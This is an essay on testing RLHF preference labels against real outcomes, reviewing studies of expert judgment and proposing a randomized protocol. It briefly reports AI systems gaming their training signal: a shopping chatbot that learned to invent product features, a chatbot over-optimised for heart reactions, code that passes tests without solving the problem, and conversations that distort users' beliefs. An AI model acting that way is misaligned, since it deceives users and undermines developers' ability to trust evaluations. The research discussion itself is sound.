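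A hundred hours is a lot of work per idea, so other researchers have used methods that take less work to decide which idea is better. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, built a benchmark of 3,056 comparisons for reward models that judge research ideas. The better idea is the one whose paper did better in peer review in 1,865 comparisons, the one whose paper collected citations faster in 1,091, and the one that two experts preferred in the other 100. None of these criteria directly measures whether the idea worked.

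Citations come later and from other people, but they are a stand-in for quality. Peer review happens after the experiments, but it is still a judgment of the whole paper. Xin and colleagues checked their answer key by asking people to judge the ideas behind 200 comparisons, and these judgments matched the key 84.5% of the time. At least for the part of the key based on peer review, this figure again measures agreement between opinions.

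The best of 23 existing evaluators picked the accepted paper in 62.8% of pairs and the more cited paper in 60.6%. The model that Xin and colleagues trained for this task was right in 67.8% and 72.4% of pairs. Eight general reward models, trained to rate chatbot answers, did no better than guessing, with accuracies of 48% to 52% on acceptance and 44% to 51% on citations.

Fifty of the expert comparisons paired a human idea with an AI one. The general reward models matched the experts' choices in only 8% to 41% of these, while one version of the new model matched all 50. A perfect score on such a subjective question is suspicious. The training data included pairs of human and AI ideas, so the model may have learned to recognize which idea a person wrote.

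*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses expert preference itself as the standard for ranking AI systems. In the study, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 choices between AI-written ideas. Recalculating the ranking with a random half of the experts hardly changed it (the average correlation was 0.98), so another group of similar experts would probably produce the same ranking. But the top systems may not have the ideas most likely to work, since the experts in the 2025 study preferred AI ideas that later lost their lead.

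Experts can also disagree often about single choices even when the overall ranking is stable. Two experts who judged the same pair of ideas agreed only 56.8% of the time on which was better overall, with ties counting as half.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Web designers are a clear case of experts who agree without being right. Companies often compare two versions of a page by showing each to a random share of visitors and counting how many buy something or sign up. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* describes a test in which 15 people with at least two years' experience running such experiments saw both versions and picked the winner. The test used 50 experiments, all with statistically significant results, and the original page had won half of them.

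The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time (confidence interval about 38% to 59%), and their majority vote was right in 24 of the 50 cases. They were about as accurate when they felt confident (49.3%). Yet any two of them agreed about three-quarters of the time, far more often than the language specialists did.

We can estimate how much independent information such a group contains:

Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

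Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their answers to the same question. If ρ is zero, 15 judges count as 15 independent judges. In this test ρ was 0.54, so the 15 practitioners counted as about 1.8 independent judges. Adding another hundred with the same training would barely raise that number.

The researchers work for a company that sells AI predictions of these experiments, so they had a reason to want human experts to look bad. But their own model did little better. On the experiments with significant results, they couldn't show that it beat chance unless it skipped the half of the cases where it was least sure. An older survey by the experimentation specialist Ron Kohavi also supports the finding about human experts. More than 200 professionals tried to predict the results of eight experiments, with a prize for getting six right. Nobody did, and the average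 was 2.3 correct.

The company also found that expert opinion may have affected the recorded outcomes. Its data came from an agency that had named a winner for every experiment, including the 44% without a statistically significant difference. The AI model agreed with these doubtful winners slightly more than with the reliable ones. If the doubtful winners were merely noisy, it should have agreed with them less. Perhaps the agency's staff shared the model's beliefs about good design and these influenced which version they declared the winner. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is a good reason to exclude unclear results, as the test of the 15 practitioners did.

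In *Do we know a successful teacher when we see one?*, Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioğlu (2011) ran three experiments in which judges watched teachers at work and rated them. The researchers already knew each teacher's effect on pupils' achievement. The judges agreed with each other but were poor at identifying the effective teachers.

Gargani and Strong (2014), in *Can We Identify a Successful Teacher Better, Faster, and Cheaper?*, report that judges from a variety of backgrounds tried to identify effective teachers from videos. Some relied on intuition and others used an established observation checklist, but no group beat chance. In one set of videos, the effective teachers' pupils had made clearly larger test-score gains than the district average in each of the previous three years, while the other teachers' pupils had made average or smaller gains every year. Test scores, however, capture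 only part of what a good teacher does.

Gargani and Strong suspected that judges were responding to things they liked in a teacher that were unrelated to how much pupils learned. For example, suppose five judges compare pairs of options in which one option has a feature they like, such as a lively manner, and each judge independently picks that option 80% of the time.

| How often the option with the feature is better | Two judges agree | One judge is right | Majority of five is right |
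|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 44% | 41% |
| 50% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 56% | 59% |
| 90% | 68% | 74% | 85% |

The judges agree equally often in every row, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the feature is a good guide. Voting raises the share of pairs in which they follow the feature from 80% to 94%. This makes their choices more accurate when the feature usually marks the better option and less accurate when it usually marks the worse one.

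For research ideas, one such feature may be complicated mathematics. Wen and colleagues found that the specialists often chose the more mathematical method in pairs where it had lost. The web designers' shared beliefs were probably common rules of thumb about what makes a page effective.

Telling judges what to look for may help if they are looking at the wrong things. Gargani and Strong designed a short checklist to predict pupils' gains, with six items such as the clarity of the explanation and how well the pupils seemed to understand. In its first trial, two undergraduates with no teaching experience used a longer version to score six teachers on video. The four teachers with the highest scores were the four whose pupils had made large gains. Guessing would pick the right four one time in 15, so the trial is weak evidence by itself. They ran six more trials and report that raters with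 four hours' training did as well as or better than users of much longer checklists. Gargani and Strong were testing their own checklist, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

### When a group does better than its members

Experts who disagree can be wrong too, but their mistakes partly cancel out. In the crowdfunding contest that Csaszar and colleagues ran in late 2025, three investors with business-school training ranked the 30 projects by how much money they would raise. Their rankings were only modestly similar, and they put between 52% and 67% of project pairs in the right order. A ranking based on the choices of 346 managers got 56% of pairs right, and the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 79%.

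The managers look much better when judged by how much money their top picks raised. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, while the top five of the most accurate investor raised only 50% as much. The projects raised from $10 to $481,926, and the managers' mistakes mostly involved projects that raised little. Pairwise accuracy counts misordering two unsuccessful projects as heavily as failing to spot the biggest success. For someone with money to invest, the managers' ranking would have been more useful than the investor's.

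Economists and psychologists did better still as a group when they predicted what motivates people. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. The researchers varied the incentive, for example by paying for points or telling workers how others had done. They showed 208 academics the results for three rates of pay and asked them to predict the average score under 15 other incentives. To avoid leaking the answers, the researchers didn't look at the full results until the forecasts were in.

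The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, according to the 2017 version of the paper, and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging just five forecasts brought a large improvement. By contrast, the web designers' majority vote was no better than a single practitioner. The academics' errors must have differed enough to mostly cancel out when averaged.

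The academics were better than students and online workers at predicting the actual scores, but not at ranking the incentives. In every group, a typical person's ranking correlated at about 0.4 with the true one, which means picking the better of two incentives about 64% of the time if the scores follow bell curves. The group rankings were far better, with correlations of 0.83 for the academics and 0.95 for the online workers. With only 15 incentives, the difference between those two figures may be luck, but the online workers were clearly useful judges of which incentive would work better. A preference label also records only which option is better, so expertise may add less to it than to a numerical forecast.

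Credentials didn't identify the best forecasters. Full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors. Academics with more citations did no better than others, and neither did those who had worked on the incentive in question. Accuracy on some of the incentives predicted accuracy on the rest better than credentials did, especially among people who weren't academic experts. DellaVigna and Pope used this accuracy, along with signs of effort and confidence, to select a fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students. On forecasts not used in the selection, this group was 15% more accurate than the academics. When asked who would forecast best, the academics had expected highly cited experts to do better, and doctoral students worse, than each group actually did.

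## How could later outcomes be used to test preference labels?

Researchers could test preference labels by randomly giving each user one of the two answers that raters compared, then checking whether the preferred answer led to better results. They have already tried most parts of such a test, but separately. Researchers can use outcomes to check only the predictions in a label, so they first have to distinguish those from the rater's values.

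### Prediction and value

"This medical answer is better" can mean that the patient will do better by following it. It can also mean that the answer is clearer or kinder, or that it recommends a risk worth taking.

Suppose answer A recommends a treatment that cures 70% of patients but leaves 10% with a lasting side effect. Answer B recommends one that cures 60% and has no side effects. If the side effect is h times as bad as staying ill, A is better when:

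0.70 − 0.10 × h > 0.60

So A is better if h is below 1. One rater may prefer B because they wrongly think the side effect is common. Another may know the true rates but mind the side effect more. Both record the same label. Following up enough patients would show that the first rater was mistaken, but not that the second was.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, recommends splitting labels into separate questions and treating each according to its purpose. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on preference labels.) The table adapts Coyne's distinctions:

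| Purpose of the label | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Apply the developer's own judgment to new cases | Compare it with the developer's answers |
| Give evidence about a fact | Compare raters with each other, or with a later outcome |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Check that the raters are a fair sample of the community |
| Let representatives of the public decide | Check how the developer chose the raters |

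For facts, Coyne mentions agreement between raters. A later outcome is a stronger check, because raters can agree on a mistake.

Some developers check raters against experts. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on judging AI-generated images, accepted only raters who matched professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time. Artists' taste may be a reasonable standard for images, but a similar test for medical answers would select raters who share the experts' opinions, including any that are wrong.

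Researchers can still check whether a rater's values are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking the same question again later and in different words, and checking whether the answers predict what people actually choose. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much unstable answers can affect the labels, but it doesn't show which verdict was right.

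### What raters believe

A rater's prediction depends on what they think will happen next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in both videos, but in one it drove faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, some participants had watched the car drive well, while others had watched it drift across lanes and crash.

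People who had seen the crash were more likely than those who saw the other video to prefer the cautious driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups of 46, the one who saw the crash would have given the more cautious answers about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. A third group saw neither video and did not differ significantly from the other two.

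People who rate medical advice have to make similar guesses, because an instruction such as "stop if you feel dizzy" is only useful if patients understand and follow it.

Wrong beliefs can also make training less effective. Dandekar and colleagues simulated a robot that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and trained it on labels based on different assumed error rates. A robot that never slipped scored 7.92 on average with labels based on its true error rate, and 3.47 with labels based on the assumption that it moved at random half the time. Accurate assumptions worked best at three of the four error rates, but at the other, assuming a flawless robot worked better.

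The question that raters answer matters too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, used a driving game in which a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out at a random place and may hit a sheep. A route with worse decisions can therefore end with a better result, so raters need to know whether they are judging the decisions or the result. Training brought people's choices close to the intended standard. Rewording the question also had some effect, but only for some standards and settings. The paper also cites research in which raters overrode their own judgment because they knew that their answers would train a system.

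To test labels against outcomes, researchers should ask "Which answer will lead to better results?" They can ask "Which do you prefer?" as a separate question. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students answered two questions about pairs of forum replies, one written by AI and one by a real user. For each pair, they chose which reply looked more human and which they would rather endorse. Both questions were on the same page, so one answer may have influenced the other.

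### Rating advice after the consequences

Raters can avoid some of this guesswork by waiting until they know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in an imaginary shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with an 8K screen, and has to ask a chatbot which of three models has it.

In one study, a language model played the customer and compared conversations with a shopping chatbot. In one version, it gave its preference right after deciding whether to buy. In the other, it first learned whether the product met the customer's needs. The researchers then trained one chatbot on each set of preferences. The chatbot trained on the immediate preferences learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

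Liang and colleagues also tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable product and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid. People were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so a developer relying on immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the more honest one.

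In this shop, a single hidden fact largely decides whether the advice was good, which is seldom true of advice about a career or an illness. The outcomes used in training were simulated, so they were predictions too. Their advantage is that the chatbot's sales talk can't influence them, but if the simulation is inaccurate, raters will learn the wrong things from it.

Feedback from real users is less reassuring, even when it comes after the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. The conversations that AI identified as ones where the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

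The share of positive feedback was well below average when users had acted against their own values, which they often said they regretted. But it was above average when users had come to believe something false. Later feedback therefore reveals a mistake only if the user notices it, so a good test also needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

### A protocol

| Step | Has anyone tried it? |
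|---|---|
| 1. Choose the outcome before anyone labels | Yes, in simulations and in studies of other judgments |
| 2. Have experts and non-experts choose blind | Yes |
| 3. Have them state a probability | Yes in forecasting, but a proposal for preference labels |
| 4. Give the two answers to users at random, or run both | Yes, but not to score raters' labels |
| 5. Apply simple rules to the same pairs | Yes in medicine, but a proposal here |
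| 6. Score everyone and correct for noise | A proposal here |
| 7. Test whether expert labels add information | Yes with doctors, but a proposal here |
| 8. Train a reward model on each set of labels and compare results | In part |

For advice about back pain, the outcome could be whether people have returned to their normal activities after six weeks. Researchers should decide in advance how to count people who drop out, and whoever measures the outcome shouldn't know which answer each person received. Researchers should use questions that many people ask, because at least two comparable users need to receive answers to the same question.

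**Collecting the labels.** Raters see the answers in random order, without knowing who or what wrote them, and state how likely the first answer is to lead to better results. Many developers already ask whether an answer is "much" or "slightly" better. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checked whether stronger preferences in one dataset predicted that another rater would agree. The results supported using these ratings, but did not show that they can be treated as probabilities. The Brier score requires a probability, so it can't be used to score a rating such as "much better".

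Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) showed in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* that it is practical to assign which answers people receive. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to different kinds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later. Three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being had improved no more than the control group's.

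People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who didn't. But this was just as true in the control group, so it may reflect the kind of person who follows advice. Researchers should compare everyone who received answer A with everyone who received answer B, whether or not they acted on it. They should also ignore the labels when choosing which answers to test, to avoid missing-outcome bias.

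Written scenarios with known answers give results faster than waiting for real outcomes. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a randomized trial in which nearly 1,300 people tried to identify the condition in medical scenarios and decide what to do. Sometimes researchers don't need users because they can test both options directly. For example, if two AI models write programs for the same task, researchers can run both programs through the same tests.

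The test could also include simple rules, such as "prefer the longer answer" or a checklist for medical answers with items like whether the answer lists warning signs and explains when to see a doctor. The rules, like the outcome, need to be set in advance.

Researchers can score raters' choices by pairwise accuracy and their probabilities by the Brier score, then allow for luck in the outcomes. They should also ask raters to judge some pairs twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". Because two opposite choices can't both be right, average accuracy across the two rounds can't exceed about 79% for the "slightly better" pairs.

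Researchers can test whether experts' choices add information beyond length and checklist score by taking pairs of answers that match on both and checking whether the answers the experts chose still lead to better results.

The last step is to compare three reward models, one trained on the experts' labels, one on the non-experts' labels and one on the simple rule's choices. This comparison is useful because a chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so the most accurate labels won't necessarily produce the best chatbot.

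Training a full chatbot for each reward model would be expensive. A cheaper method is to generate many answers to each question and select the one that each reward model scores highest. Sharma and colleagues used this method, with 32 answers to each of 360 prompts, to test an ordinary preference model (another name for a reward model). Selecting its top-scoring answers barely changed the share of answers that could undermine users' own judgment. In the proposed test, researchers would randomly assign new users to receive answers selected by different reward models and compare the results.

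Researchers have compared label sets this way in games, where they know the true score. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), labels from people trained to judge decisions led to near-optimal play more often than a control group's labels did. Labels from people trained to add up points led to comparatively poor play.

A fourth reward model could learn from user behavior instead of raters' labels. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on feedback in real conversations matched or beat conventional ones on standard tests. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. *Improving Generative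 Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Meta's live tests of an ad-writing model trained with a reward model.

### How many pairs would it take?

Suppose advice A helps 60% of users and advice B helps 50%, and one user receives each.

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only A's user benefits | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
| Only B's user benefits | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% |
| Both benefit | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
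| Neither benefits | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% |

Half the pairs end in a tie. A wins 30 of every 50 decisive pairs, so even a perfect rater, who always picks A, scores only 60% on them. A rater who correctly picks A 80% of the time scores:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

The number of decisive pairs needed to tell a score of m from guessing is roughly:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(m(1 − m)))² / (m − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of mistaking a guesser for a rater who does better or worse than chance. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the rater's skill. With m at 0.56, the study needs about 540 decisive pairs, or 1,080 pairs in all, which takes 2,160 users. Luettgau and colleagues recruited slightly more than that. If A were only 5 percentage points better than B, the study would need about four times as many users.

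Such a study could show that the rater isn't guessing, but it would not measure their skill precisely. The margin of error on the 56% is about 4 points. Correcting for noise raises the 56% to the true 80%, but also multiplies the margin by five, to about 21 points.

Having more users per answer makes each pair more informative:

| Users per answer | Ties | How often A wins a decisive pair | Score of the 80% rater | Pairs needed | Users needed |
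|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 56% | 1,080 | 2,160 |
| 10 | 16% | 70% | 62% | 150 | 3,000 |
| 25 | 9% | 79% | 67% | 70 | 3,500 |
| 100 | 2% | 93% | 76% | 27 | 5,400 |

The best choice depends on whether users or raters are harder to find. The language specialists who compared research ideas spent nine minutes on each pair on average. At that pace, an expert would need 162 hours to judge 1,080 pairs, but less than 23 hours to judge 150. Having ten users per answer would therefore save each expert about 140 hours but require 840 more users. With only 27 pairs, the result would depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

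Showing that experts beat a simple rule is much harder. Suppose the experts pick the better answer 80% of the time and the rule does so 70% of the time, with independent errors. With one user per answer, they would score 56% and 54%, and the study would need about 15,000 pairs to detect the difference. The experts and the rule choose differently in only 38% of pairs, and the other pairs can't help determine which is more accurate. If researchers collect outcomes only where the choices differ, they need about 5,700 pairs and 11,400 users. They would also need to test a random sample of the remaining pairs to estimate the overall accuracy of each.

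A large AI company could run a test of this size, at least for outcomes it can record automatically. In one of Meta's live tests, each of three versions of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

### Slow, narrow and open to gaming

The test can still be useful if the developer has replaced the model that gave the advice by the time researchers know whether someone's back pain has improved. It mainly tests the raters and their instructions, which the developer can keep using with newer models. It also needs outcomes for only a sample of the labels. The developer would still have to repeat it occasionally, because raters who can spot a weak model's mistakes may miss a stronger model's.

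Faster outcomes can help if they predict the slower ones. Han and colleagues checked whether hearts predicted which users would still be active in their second week. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8% higher. If half the users would otherwise stay, that means only about 52% would. Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes like this can be much harder for a reward model to predict. Staying active also doesn't show that users benefit, since people may keep using a chatbot that is bad for them.

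A single outcome also captures only part of an answer's effects. A study that measures only back pain may miss that one answer frightened people or encouraged them to take too many painkillers. Researchers can measure several outcomes, as Luettgau and colleagues did with questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and other aspects of well-being. But if one answer relieves more pain and the other causes less anxiety, the outcomes can show how large the trade-off is, and someone still has to judge how much each matters.

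Rare harms are a bigger problem for this kind of test. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 (0.076%). In a study with 2,160 users, researchers would expect one or two such conversations, far too few to compare two answers. Researchers also can't ethically give people advice that they expect to be dangerous. Luettgau and colleagues used an automatic filter to replace potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. For dangerous advice, developers will still need expert review and simulated cases.

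The objection about gaming is strongest when the developer also trains the chatbot on the outcome. Han and colleagues trained versions of a chatbot that gave different weights to the predicted chance of receiving a heart. The version with the largest weight received 28% more hearts than the version trained without this signal, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Heavy training on hearts could also make the chatbot end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

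Developers can reduce this risk by reserving at least one outcome for testing and never training on it. The chatbot shouldn't be able to change that outcome just by pleasing the user. In the imaginary shop, a chatbot could talk a customer into a high rating, but it couldn't change the television's resolution. Objective outcomes need some protection too, because a model that has seen the tests for a program can write code that passes them without solving the general problem. Developers should therefore keep some tests hidden and replace them regularly.
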